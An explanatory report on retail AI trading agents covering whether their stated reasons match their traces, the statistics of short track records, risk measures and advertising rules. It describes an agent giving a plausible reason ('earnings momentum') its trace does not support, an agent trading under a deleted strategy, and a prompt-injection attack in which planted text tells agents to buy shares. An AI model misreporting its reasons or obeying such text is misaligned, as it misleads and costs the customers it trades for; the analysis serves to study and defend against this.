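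A model's objections to orders are the only kind of reporting that a brokerage has described as a nuisance. According to Robinhood's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors in July that models were unfamiliar with trading, that "sometimes they'll fight you", and that customers had to work hard to get a model to do what they wanted. He said Robinhood was working to address this.

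Whether that is good for customers depends on what the models were objecting to. A general reluctance to trade only gets in the way of someone who has made up their mind. A warning that an order would put 90% of the account into one stock is useful even if the customer goes ahead. Tenev did not distinguish between the two. If Robinhood's changes suppress both, a customer who sees no objection will not know whether the agent found no problem or was instructed not to raise one. An objection can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues found that models stuck to their first judgments as contrary evidence built up, so an agent that keeps objecting may just be slow to update.

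### Checking "earnings momentum"

Suppose an agent buys 20 shares of Halden, an invented toolmaker, and the panel reads: "Bought on earnings momentum. Profits have beaten forecasts two quarters in a row." Earnings momentum is the idea that a company whose profits keep improving will also see its share price keep rising, so the reason is plausible. The agent's trace up to the purchase contains these steps:

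| Time | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:40 | Scans for stocks up more than 5% today | 12 stocks, including Halden, up 7.1% |
| 10:12:58 | Gets Halden's price | $25.00 |
| 10:13:10 | Searches for news on Halden | A takeover rumor and two posts about the price jump |
| 10:13:40 | Checks available cash | $1,900 |
| 10:13:52 | Simulates an order for 20 shares | No warnings |
| 10:14:01 | Places the order | 20 shares bought for $500 |

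The stated reason requires profits and forecasts for two quarters, but none of these steps returned either. How much their absence proves depends on how the agent gets its information. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading benchmark in which agents start with current prices and their holdings and must fetch everything else with tools. In a system like that, an agent that hasn't looked up earnings has no current earnings data. In other systems, the customer would also have to check the agent's instructions and any notes it keeps between sessions.

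The model might have learned older earnings from its training data, but probably not the latest quarter's. HindsightBench, a 2026 test that Ren and colleagues cite, found that current models' knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their developers stated.

The agent may have bought Halden for another reason, since the trace shows that it found the stock by looking for ones that had jumped that day. A developer could test this by rerunning the decision with altered inputs. One rerun would not be enough, because Khatchadourian's 2026 study of financial agents found that leading models gave repeatable decisions only 50% to 96% of the time. Suppose the agent buys Halden in 9 of 10 reruns with the original inputs, in 1 of 10 with the price jump removed, and in 8 of 10 with two poor earnings reports added. The main cause would then appear to be the price jump rather than earnings.

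A customer who believes the panel's explanation would expect the agent to hold Halden at least until the next earnings report, but an agent chasing a price jump may sell the same afternoon.

A customer with access to the trace could see in a few minutes that the earnings data was missing, but would need a developer for the reruns. An earnings lookup in the trace would not have proved that the stated reason was faithful. The agent could have read the report and still bought because of the jump.

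### Making reasons checkable

The Halden explanation would have failed sooner if the dashboard had required a source for each claim. LEDGER, a 2026 design by Kim, Miao and Liu, builds a graph that connects an agent's claims to the evidence in its trace. Hu and colleagues propose a related method, cited in *AStockArena* (2026), that also ties both to what the agent executed. Under either method, "profits have beaten forecasts" would have had no earnings data to link to, so the dashboard could have flagged it as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend a similar flag for claims about results. For example, if an agent writes that it confirmed a sale, the interface should link to the step that confirmed it.

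A link shows that a source exists, but the source may be wrong. *Loyal Agents* (2026) scored agents' reasons by how well the cited evidence supported them. Among correct decisions, training raised the average score from 0.76–0.81 to 0.94–0.99 out of 1. But one agent's only reason for going ahead was a claim of scarcity that the other side had invented. A trading agent could also cite a promoter's post about a stock, though the link would at least let the customer see that the claim came from a promoter.

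Some sources are themselves summaries. Robinhood's planned data subscriptions include one from a company called Wendy that combines several market measures into a single reading and explains it. A link to that reading would not show the customer the underlying numbers.

A reason is easier to test if it includes the conditions that would reverse the trade. The Halden panel might add, "Sell if next quarter's profit misses the forecast." The customer can then predict what the agent will do and later check whether it did. If the profit misses and the agent keeps the shares, either the stated reason was not the real one or the agent's reasoning has since changed and the customer should get a new explanation. Alpha Arena's exit plans could serve this purpose. A condition like "Sell if conditions worsen" is too vague to test, because almost any later decision would fit it.

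The dashboard should also save a timestamped reason before the order executes, in a form the agent cannot edit. This prevents the agent from fitting its explanation to the result. The original explanation may still be false, so it should be saved with other records. Ren and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs and their sources, the model version, any human approval and the broker's confirmation of the trade. Someone could then rerun the Halden decision months later with the same model and data, if the model is still available.

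None of the reviewed studies recorded enough information to reconstruct a decision fully. Alpha Arena and the tracking platform NextFund came close by recording the inputs, the reasoning and the link to each order. Neither recorded both the model version and any human intervention, so a reviewer who got a different decision on a rerun could not rule out a change in the model.

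## The track record and how little a short one proves

Customers may care less about an agent's reasons if it has been making money. A dashboard can accurately show past results as a percentage, a chart or a rank, but over a few months, luck and the direction of the market usually affect those results far more than skill does.

### Two returns for one account

If nobody adds or withdraws money, an account's return is the change in its value divided by its starting value. But customers may add money at any time.

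Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 and the agent gains 20% in the first month, which brings the account to $1,200. The customer then deposits another $4,800. In the second month the agent loses 10% of the $6,000, leaving $5,400. There are two standard ways to calculate the return:

- Time-weighted return multiplies the monthly results and ignores how much money was in the account: 1.20 × 0.90 − 1 = +8%.
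- Money-weighted return is the steady rate at which the deposits would have grown or shrunk to the final balance: −5.9% a month, or −11.5% over the two months.

The customer paid in $5,800 and lost $400, yet a panel could truthfully show a time-weighted gain of 8%. That figure is the fairer measure of the agent, which did not choose when the deposit arrived. The money-weighted figure shows what happened to the customer's money. A plain chart of the account's value would be more misleading than either, because it would rise from $1,000 to $5,400 mostly because of the deposit.

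Dashboards can also make a short record look spectacular by annualizing it, which assumes the same growth continues for a year. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, a public leaderboard of simulated trading. Holding Tesla stock in August and September 2025 returned 46.88%. The annualized figure was 962%, which would require the same two-month gain about six times in a row.

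### Costs, tax and a fair comparison

The return should be what remains after everything the customer pays, including subscriptions and model charges. Each trade can also carry a fee and a slightly worse price than the one on the screen. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency platform that charged 2.3% per trade, so a holding had to rise by nearly 5% before an agent could sell it at a profit.

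Small costs matter too if an agent trades often. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had a model rate the tone of news headlines, and its ratings slightly predicted the next day's returns. But following them meant replacing 82% of the top-rated stocks every day, and a cost of 0.027% per trade would have wiped out the advantage.

Simulated results often leave such costs out. Agent Market Arena's published formula multiplies each day's price change by 1 for "buy", −1 for "sell" and 0 for "hold", and deducts no costs. A "hold" day therefore has a return of zero, although the paper describes holding as keeping the current position.

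Tax depends on the customer, so a dashboard can only estimate it. In the United States, gains on investments held for a year or less count as ordinary income. A customer in the 24% federal bracket would keep $760 of a $1,000 gain. If the agent sells a stock at a loss and buys it back within 30 days, the customer generally can't deduct the loss right away. An agent that keeps trading the same few stocks could easily trigger this rule.

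To judge a return, users also need a benchmark, the result of a simple alternative over the same days. Wang gave agents built on six models $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade 56 large US stocks once a week. From January 2 to November 11, 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%. A fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 12.1%, more than any model's average.

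In a falling market, the same benchmark can make a cautious agent look clever. The index fund lost 18.6% in 2022, and all six models did better on average, but they had kept more than half their money out of stocks. For an agent that holds half its account in cash, a fairer benchmark is half in the fund and half in short-term government debt. Wang used a more thorough version of this comparison:

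- agent's return above the risk-free rate = alpha + beta × market's return above the risk-free rate + effects of investment style + noise

Beta measures how strongly the account moves with the market. Style covers habits such as favoring fast-growing companies. Alpha is the remaining return, the part that might reflect skill at choosing stocks. None of Wang's 91 runs had an alpha distinguishable from chance, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year.

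### The Sharpe ratio and its error

A 10% gain is more impressive when it comes from steady growth than from wild swings. The Sharpe ratio accounts for this by dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. An agent that earns 8% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Dashboards usually annualize the ratio as well. They multiply a monthly ratio by the square root of 12, or a daily one by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. This works only if each period's return is unrelated to the next. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, found that a hedge fund's annual ratio could be overstated by as much as 65% when its returns were related from one month to the next.

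Lo also worked out how far a measured ratio is likely to be from the true one. For an annual Sharpe ratio S, measured over T years with q returns per year:

- standard error ≈ √((1 + S²/2q) ÷ T), which is close to 1 ÷ √T for daily returns
- t-statistic ≈ S × √T

The t-statistic compares the ratio with its random error. An agent with no skill would get a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time, so researchers often treat 2 as the minimum for taking a result seriously.

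| Length of record | Standard error | 95% margin of error | Sharpe ratio needed for a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | ±3.9 | 4.0 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | ±2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | ±2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | ±1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 years | 0.25 | ±0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent with a true ratio of 1, which is very good, therefore needs about four years to reach 2. One with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about sixteen. These estimates are optimistic, because bad luck would leave about half of such agents short of 2 after that long.

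Real data fit the formula well. Wang found that the 95% interval for a typical run of about a year was 3.9 wide, almost exactly what the table predicts. Even with ten years of data, from 2011 to 2020, the presentation *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives an interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the Sharpe ratio of the whole US stock market.

Robinhood opened its platform to agents on May 27, 2026, so in early December no agent there had a record much longer than six months. The formula depends on the number of years, so a chart that refreshes every second provides almost no more evidence of skill than one that refreshes daily.

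### The best of a hundred agents without skill

These margins of error apply to an agent that the customer picked before seeing its results. Customers more often see an agent because its results were good. It may be first on a leaderboard, or the only one of dozens of versions that the seller kept.

Imagine 100 agents with no skill, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, trading for three months. With a standard error of 2, about two-thirds of them will show ratios between −2 and 2, but a few will land much further out. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the best result to expect from N independent tries:

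- expected best ≈ (1 ÷ √T) × [0.423 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and e is about 2.718. With 100 agents, the part in brackets is about 2.53. Three months is a quarter of a year, so 1 ÷ √T is 2. The best agent would therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 5, which on its own would look like overwhelming evidence of skill.

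A longer track record reduces the effect of luck only slowly. It would take more than six years for the expected best Sharpe ratio among 100 unskilled agents to fall to 1. Having fewer agents doesn't solve the problem either, since Bailey and colleagues calculate that the best of just ten would show a ratio of 1.57 after a year.

The 100 agents in this example are independent, unlike real agents. On the platform that Barton and colleagues studied, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same cryptocurrency token within one hour. A hundred agents that behave this similarly may amount to only ten or twenty independent tries. The best agent would then stand out less, but one lucky token could improve dozens of records at once.

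On the same platform, customers funded 3,505 agents with their own cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. The median agent ended with about half the money it had received, but 16.2% made a profit. A seller could have displayed more than 500 profitable agents, all with real results, even though most agents lost money.

If those winners had skill, they should tend to keep winning. Barton and colleagues tested this in a second group of several hundred agents, most of which traded simulated money. An agent's rank in one period had almost no relation to its rank in the next, with a correlation of 0.018, where 1 would mean an identical order. Chance also produced large differences between copies of the same agent that ran 15 minutes apart. In one case, one copy made $21 and the other lost $88. In another, one made $17 and the other lost $38.

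The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this kind of selection. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to account for the number of tries and for returns that don't follow the normal curve, such as many small gains and a rare large loss. In simplified form, it compares the displayed ratio with the best one that luck would produce:

- deflated Sharpe ratio ≈ normal probability of (displayed ratio − expected best from luck) ÷ standard error

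A dashboard might show a ratio of 4 for an agent after three months. If that agent was the only one tried, the ratio expected from luck is zero, and the formula gives a score of 0.98. If it was the best of 100, the ratio expected from luck is 5.06, so the calculation is (4 − 5.06) ÷ 2, or about −0.5, and the score falls to 0.30. The best of 100 would need a ratio above 8 to reach 0.95, a common standard.

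A score of 0.30 does not mean that the agent has a 30% chance of being skilled, because that chance also depends on how common skilled agents are. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five frequent errors in interpreting the ratio.

The correction works only if someone counts all the tries, including those that failed. A customer who tests eight sets of instructions and keeps the best has also selected from several tries, and the dashboard may show only the set they kept.

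### One chart, several agents

A long record may not describe the agent that is trading today. A Robinhood customer who switches models when the free period for GPT-6 Luna ends will have two agents' results in one account. In Agent Market Arena, one trading system lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash over the same two months. Another system had identical results with all five models, and a customer can't tell in advance whether changing the model will affect their own system's results.

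Changing one sentence in the instructions can matter as much. When Wang told agents to keep at least 30% of the account in cash if the market looked uncertain or risky, the average share held in stocks fell by 30 percentage points. A chart that combined results from before and after this edit would not accurately show how either version performed.

Sometimes an edit doesn't take effect. Barton and colleagues describe an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. The track record then results from the old instructions, even though the screen shows the new ones.

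The market may also change while the agent stays the same. In another of Wang's tests, a rule to always hold 30% in cash raised returns by 11.9 percentage points in 2022, when stocks fell. The same rule lowered returns by 21.4 points in 2020, when stocks crashed and then recovered quickly. Someone who saw only the 2022 record would have thought the rule showed good judgment.

### Backtests and models that remember

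A seller without years of real results can run a backtest, which simulates trading on past prices. Backtests of language models are hard to trust because the models' training data may include what happened next. An agent that buys Nvidia in a simulation of early 2023 may be drawing on articles about Nvidia's later rise.

Wang tested this memory directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any market data, how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the actual ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

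The memory did not clearly help the model trade. Its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' real names than when Wang disguised them. But other trading systems may rely more on what their models remember. *Profit Mirage*, a study Wang cites, found that backtested profits disappeared once the test period moved past the end of the models' training data.

Backtests can also mistakenly let an agent trade on news before it was published. Suppose a company announces good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. If the software matches news to prices by date alone, the simulated agent can read the announcement and still buy at the 4:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a stock after good company news and betting against it after bad news. With this timing error, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When the simulation released each headline at its actual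 time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

Few customers could find such an error, and asking an AI agent to check the backtest only partly solves the problem. *Backtrader-Bench* (2026) gave agents tools to run the code and tested them on multiple-choice questions about backtests. The best, using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, answered 90% correctly.

### What live contests have found

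Live contests avoid these leaks because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. But they can't be rerun over the same days, so most produce one short record per agent.

Alpha Arena gave each of its six models $10,000 of real money. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max won the first season with $12,231, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. The six accounts together lost about 30%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, while the balance ForkLog reports implies 59%.

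AI-Trader, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, ran six models in three markets. The table compares these contests with Agent Market Arena's results for Tesla.

| Contest | Period | Money | Agents' returns | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Market Arena, Tesla | Aug 1–Sep 30, 2025 | Simulated | −38.7% to +40.8% | Holding Tesla: +46.9% |
| AI-Trader, US stocks | Oct 1–Nov 7, 2025 | Simulated | −0.1% to +9.6% | Nasdaq-100 fund: +1.9% |
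| AI-Trader, Chinese stocks | Oct 1–Nov 7, 2025 | Simulated | −3.9% to +1.3% | SSE 50 index: +1.7% |
| AI-Trader, cryptocurrency | Nov 1–14, 2025 | Simulated | −18.6% to −12.2% | Cryptocurrency index: −14.3% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | About two weeks, to Nov 3, 2025 | $10,000 each, real | −59% to +22% | None reported |

The winning agent on Tesla had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, high enough to distinguish from zero even after two months. But buying and holding Tesla had a ratio of 6.00 and a higher return, so the agent's record mostly shows that Tesla's stock rose. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies". Their own Tesla results contradict this, since no agent there earned a higher return than holding the stock.

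AI-Trader offers some evidence that differences between models persist. MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 took the top two places in both US stocks and cryptocurrency, and the other four models finished in the same order in both. However, Fan and colleagues ran these tests for only a few weeks. Qwen3 Max, which won Alpha Arena, came fifth of six in US stocks and cryptocurrency and last in Chinese stocks. The contests had different rules, but a customer who chose a model by its rank in one could not have relied on that rank in the other.

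Larger and newer studies are no more encouraging. In the second group that Barton and colleagues followed, from June to August 2026, 15% of the agents active in the final week made money, compared with 53% of human traders on the same exchange. The researchers drew those traders from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have favored successful ones. Most of the agents also had an advantage, because their simulated accounts always traded at the displayed price and paid no financing charges. In options trading, Luo and colleagues found that the typical result was a loss in every type of task they set.

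Wang repeated runs to see how much a single result could vary. Two runs of the same model over the same period, with only a random setting changed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. A leaderboard with one run per model could therefore rank many models in the wrong order.

None of these live contests included the strongest models of late 2026, and Wang tested only small and mid-size ones. Barton and colleagues compared three more capable models on 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent than two Qwen models when given the same situation again, but its choices were no more profitable. Better models may still trade better, but a customer would need much longer records to see the difference.

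### What advertising rules require

US rules restrict the advertising of simulated results, but the restrictions depend on who is advertising. The Securities and Exchange Commission's marketing rule applies to investment advisers and classes backtests as "hypothetical performance". An adviser may advertise such results only if it has policies to ensure that they suit the intended audience's finances and goals. It must also explain the assumptions, risks and limitations. The commission has said that advisers generally can't meet these conditions in advertisements to the general public. Advisers that show returns before fees must generally also show returns after fees.

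In August 2023, the commission charged Titan Global Capital Management, an adviser that sold through a mobile app, with breaking this rule. Titan had advertised annualized returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. It reached that figure by assuming that the first three weeks' results would continue for a whole year. Titan agreed to pay more than $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

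Advisers on futures and other derivatives must attach a standard warning to simulated results. It includes the point that simulated trading programs are "designed with the benefit of hindsight". FINRA has long barred brokerages from most performance forecasts in material for retail customers.

These rules may not cover a trading agent's track record. A software company may argue that it sells a tool rather than investment advice, and a university leaderboard isn't an advertisement. Robinhood's agentic accounts are legally self-directed, and showing customers their own past results isn't the same as advertising a strategy. General bans on fraud still apply, but they don't require anyone to display a margin of error.

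### A more honest panel

A dashboard could use data the brokerage already holds to calculate most of what is missing. This example is for an invented agent after three months of trading.

| Panel entry | Example | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's return after costs | +6.0%, time-weighted | Ignoring fees and subscriptions |
| Customer's own result | −$140 | Assuming that the agent's gain was also the customer's |
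| Fair benchmark | +5.1% from an index fund and cash in similar proportions | Crediting the agent for a rising market |
| Sharpe ratio with its 95% interval | 2.1 (−1.8 to 6.0) | Treating a short record as proof |
| Number of agents tried | Best of 40; luck alone would give about 4.4 | Mistaking the luckiest agent for a skilled one |
| Start of the current version | September 1, when the model changed | Crediting this agent with another one's results |
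| Type of record | Real trades only | Mixing backtests with actual results |

The number of agents tried is the hardest entry to get right. A brokerage can count the agents on its own platform but not the versions that a seller tested elsewhere, so the panel should show when the number is unknown. It should also count closed agents, because otherwise the average record will improve whenever a customer closes a losing agent.

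Many customers won't know what a Sharpe ratio is, and an interval from −1.8 to 6.0 may mean little to them. For this agent, the panel could put a plain sentence above the numbers: "Three months is too short to tell whether this agent is skilled or lucky."

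## Risk figures and what they leave out

A record too short to prove skill also gives a poor idea of how much an agent could lose. Suppose an agent starts with $10,000. In 96% of weeks it gains $100, and in the other 4% it loses $3,000. On average it loses $24 a week (0.96 × $100 − 0.04 × $3,000). Yet the chance of twelve winning weeks in a row is 0.96¹², or 61%, so most customers who ran this agent for twelve weeks would see the account climb steadily to $11,200.

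A risk panel ought to warn them. Several of the usual figures would fail to.

### Volatility, drawdown and the worst weeks

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how far they typically fall from their average:

- volatility = √(sum of (each return − average return)² ÷ (number of returns − 1))

A user can read volatility as the size of an ordinary swing, up or down. If an account has a volatility of 2% a week, most weeks will end within two percentage points of its average. The example agent's long-run volatility is about $607 a week, although it never gains or loses that amount in a single week. After twelve identical weekly gains, a panel would calculate its volatility as zero.

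Maximum drawdown is the largest fall so far from a peak to a later low:

- maximum drawdown = largest value of (peak − later low) ÷ peak
- gain needed to recover = drawdown ÷ (1 − drawdown)

This is the easiest figure to picture because it describes a loss that actually happened. But it shows only the worst loss so far, and a new account has had little time for a large one to occur. The second formula shows why deep losses are hard to recover from. A 10% loss requires an 11% gain, but a 50% loss requires a 100% gain. If the example agent has a bad week right after its twelve good ones, the account falls from $11,200 to $8,200. Recovering from that 27% drawdown would take 30 winning weeks, and the chance of 30 in a row is 29%.

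Value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall both describe the worst results:

- 95% value at risk = the loss that the account should exceed in no more than 5% of periods
- 95% expected shortfall = the average loss in the worst 5% of periods

If the weekly 95% VaR is $400, the user should expect to lose more than $400 in about one week in twenty. VaR doesn't show how much more. The example agent loses money in only 4% of weeks, so all its losses fall within the worst 5% of weeks and its 95% VaR shows no loss. Its 97% VaR is $3,000.

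Expected shortfall does count those losses. The worst 5% of weeks consist of the 4% with a $3,000 loss and another 1% with a $100 gain, so the average loss is (4 × $3,000 − 1 × $100) ÷ 5, or $2,380. But a panel can calculate this only if its data includes some bad weeks.

| Weekly figure | Calculated from twelve winning weeks | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | +$100 | −$24 |
| Volatility | $0 | $607 |
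| 95% value at risk | No loss | No loss |
| 95% expected shortfall | No loss | $2,380 |

### Concentration and leverage

A dashboard can calculate concentration and leverage from what the account holds today, so neither needs a long record. The simplest measure of concentration is the share of the account in its largest holding. Another formula takes every holding into account:

- effective number of holdings = 1 ÷ sum of (each holding's share of the account)²

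Ten equal holdings give a result of ten. If one stock makes up 70% of the account and nine others share the rest equally, the result is two, even though the screen lists ten companies. The formula does not measure how similar the companies are, so ten equal holdings in chipmakers also give a result of ten.

Leverage compares the size of the positions with the customer's own money:

- leverage = total value of positions ÷ customer's own money

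A customer who has $10,000 and holds $30,000 of stock has leverage of 3. A 10% fall in the stock loses them 30% of their money, and a fall of one-third loses them all of it. Much of the evidence on leverage in small accounts comes from contracts for difference (CFDs), which are leveraged bets on the price of an asset. Peshev (2021), in *Analysing CFD Retail Investors' Performance in a Post MiFID II Environment*, studied clients of EU-regulated firms and found that more than 80% lost money. Using a lot of margin relative to the money in the account was among the biggest contributors to their losses.

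### Why selling options looks safe

Selling options can produce the example agent's results. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a stock at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose the agent sells a one-week put on a drug developer whose shares trade at $100. It collects a premium of $100, and in return it must buy 100 shares at $90 each if the buyer demands it. If the shares stay above $90, the option expires and the agent keeps the $100. If a drug trial fails and the shares fall to $59, the agent pays $9,000 for shares worth $5,900, a loss of $3,000 after the premium.

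This is much like selling insurance, where small premiums come in regularly and an occasional claim costs more than months of them. With a 4% chance each week of paying out $3,100, the agent needs to collect more than $124 a week to make money on average. But a chart of twelve winning weeks rises smoothly whether the premium is $100 or $150, so users can't tell from it whether the premium is high enough.

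Data from India shows a similar pattern among human traders. In August 2026, the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, published a study of how individuals trade derivatives. According to TradingQnA's summary, *Win Rate, Capital, Experience*, about 44% of people who mainly sold options lost money in the year to March 2026, compared with about 90% of those who only bought them. But the losing sellers lost an average of ₹5.17 million, about 40 times the losing buyers' average of ₹130,000. This ratio is only a rough indication, because the sample probably included only about 100 sellers, and they may have started with much larger accounts.

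SEBI's press release, which appears in TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), also reports that sellers were the only group with a positive median return on capital. A positive median doesn't show that selling is safe, because a median can hide rare large losses just as VaR does. It hides them for the example agent, whose median week is a $100 gain.

An agent can produce the same pattern without options by selling each stock as soon as it rises 1% and holding every losing stock in case it recovers. According to TradingQnA, 78.7% of the Indian traders who had both winning and losing quarters lost more in an average losing quarter than they gained in an average winning one.

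A stress test can reveal the danger before the first bad week by calculating how a specified market move would affect the current positions. For the put option, the dashboard could show "If this stock falls to $59, you lose $3,000" and "If it falls to zero, you lose $8,900". The brokerage can calculate both losses on the first day from the terms of the contract, but it would still have to estimate how likely such a fall is.

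### When the agent changes strategy overnight

Many risk estimates start from the account's past returns, which makes sense only if the agent's future positions will resemble its past ones.

Suppose an agent has kept $10,000 for 26 weeks in an index fund with a volatility of 2% a week. If returns follow the normal curve, the 95% VaR is about 1.65 times the volatility, or $330. On Monday morning the agent moves everything into one small biotech company with a volatility of 10% a week. The VaR should now be about $1,650. A panel that calculates VaR from the account's past 26 weekly returns would still show $330, and a week later only one of those 26 returns would come from the new strategy.

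The dashboard can correct this by applying past market movements to the current holdings. The VaR would then rise as soon as the agent bought the biotech shares. But this method relies on another unsafe assumption, that the agent will keep its holdings. If an agent borrows heavily to trade during the day and sells everything before the market closes, an evening snapshot of its holdings will show no risk.

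Human fund managers change strategy too, but a fund usually has a published mandate and colleagues who would notice the change. A trading agent can replace a whole portfolio in a few tool calls while the customer sleeps. Wang found that editing one sentence of the instructions can be enough to change the strategy, so the customer can also cause the change without realizing it.

The most dependable figure is therefore the maximum loss possible under the agent's permissions, whatever it decides to do. For an agent that can only buy stocks with the cash in its agentic account, this is the account's balance. The maximum may be higher if the agent can trade options, since Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Hard limits, which the platform enforces, can lower the maximum.

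### Risks that come from the agent

All these measures describe market risk, the chance that prices move against the account. An agent can also lose money through its own mistakes. Robinhood warns that agents can misinterpret instructions, act on incomplete or outdated information, and behave in unexpected ways, but it doesn't quantify these risks.

Some of them could be measured. This table separates what a dashboard could show from the quantities for which there is no accepted figure.

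| Risk | What a dashboard could show | No accepted figure |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | Share of orders that broke a written rule | How often the agent misjudges a loose instruction |
| Stale data | Age of the prices and news behind each order | Losses that old data is likely to cause |
| Hostile text | Share of planted test attacks that changed a trade | Chance that a new kind of attack will succeed |
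| Changed model | Date of the change, and how many past decisions the new model would make differently | Whether the new model will lose more money |
| Agents trading alike | Share of the platform's agents that bought the same stock that day | How far the price will fall if they all sell |

Even a simple rule can be ambiguous. "Sell if it drops 5%" could mean 5% below the purchase price or 5% below yesterday's close. Software can't count violations until the customer specifies which one they meant.

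Hostile text is writing that someone has planted to manipulate an AI system, an attack called prompt injection. A post about a small company might contain a hidden line telling AI agents to buy its shares. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the post as text, so it can mistake the post for instructions. Someone who already owned the shares could then sell them to the agents at a higher price. Developers can test an agent with a hundred known attacks, but if few succeed, that is only weak evidence that the next one will fail, because its author can study the agent's defenses first.

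Each customer's risk panel also leaves out the danger of many agents trading alike, and only the platform can see this crowding as it builds. On the cryptocurrency platform that Barton and colleagues studied, almost half the active agents bought the same token within one hour. Each account might have looked modest and well diversified on its own. If the agents later tried to sell at the same time, they would drive down the price that every panel was using.

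Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that the industry lacks a common way to state how reliable an agent is. They propose a profile for each agent that specifies how independently it acts, where it operates, which actions it may take and what contains it. The profile makes a claim that testers can try to disprove, for example by checking whether the agent attempts a forbidden action. A failure on a critical test blocks the profile even if average performance is high. The profile is deliberately not a single score. It also records whether the firm merely asserted the claim, tested it, or had an independent assessor test it.

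The proposal is a working draft for financial institutions, and a customer with a paragraph of instructions and a $1,250 account is unlikely to hire an assessor. Each profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it, such as a new model that could behave differently. A retail dashboard could borrow this idea and gray out its risk figures after such a change until it had recalculated them. Some risks could still be missed. Hsu and colleagues point out that when many agents share a platform, one corrupted tool could affect all of them at once without appearing in any agent's profile.

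Users can also ask the agent about risk, and Robinhood suggests the prompt "Look at my portfolio and tell me what risks I'm exposed to." The agent could give a useful answer about how concentrated the portfolio is. But it is a poor judge of its own mistakes, because an agent that has misread an instruction may repeat the misreading when it assesses the portfolio.

### Which formats people understand

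Researchers have long tried to find a display that helps ordinary investors understand risk. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, compared numerical descriptions, graphs, simulated outcomes that people drew one at a time, and a "risk tool" that combined all three. Those who used the tool felt better informed and more confident, and they took more risk. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, found that simulated outcomes considerably improved understanding. Their participants moved to riskier products and did not regret it.

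A larger attempt to repeat the 2013 result failed. Across four experiments, 3,804 people in the UK divided money between a safe deposit and a risky stock. In the first, those who started with the combined tool put an average of 53% in the stock, compared with 51% for those who read a numerical description and 52% for those who used no tool. The groups also hardly differed in perceived risk or confidence. The results may differ from the earlier ones partly because the new experiments involved 20 rounds of investing with feedback, while the earlier experiments asked for a single decision.

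The second experiment is closer to the example agent's problem. In each round, the stock had a 2% chance of losing about 70%, which made it a worse choice on average than the deposit. People who read the numerical description put 47% in the stock, compared with 52% to 56% for those who used the other tools. Among people who had already played 20 rounds, those who read the description put in 40%, compared with 48% to 54% for the others. The written numbers seem to have conveyed the rare loss better than simulations did, perhaps because a short simulation often doesn't include one.

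Even so, many readers didn't absorb the information. They had read that £100 in the stock would grow to an expected £115.43 over five years, but when the researchers later asked for that figure, the average answer was £197. A few very high guesses may have pulled the average up, but seeing the accurate number on the screen clearly did not ensure that readers remembered it.

Whether a dashboard shows risk as a percentage ("4%") or a frequency ("1 week in 25") may matter less than designers hope. *Graphs versus numbers*, a paper on gambling decisions, reports that people in earlier studies made similar choices whether they saw probabilities as numbers, histograms, pie charts or natural frequencies.

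Single risk scores are easier to read, but faults in their inputs make the scores faulty too. European investment funds have long had a score from 1 to 7 that depends largely on how much their value has fluctuated. A score based only on volatility would put the example agent in the safest class after its twelve winning weeks. The experiments above did not test such scores, so they are no evidence that a score would help customers more than a plain sentence about the possible loss.

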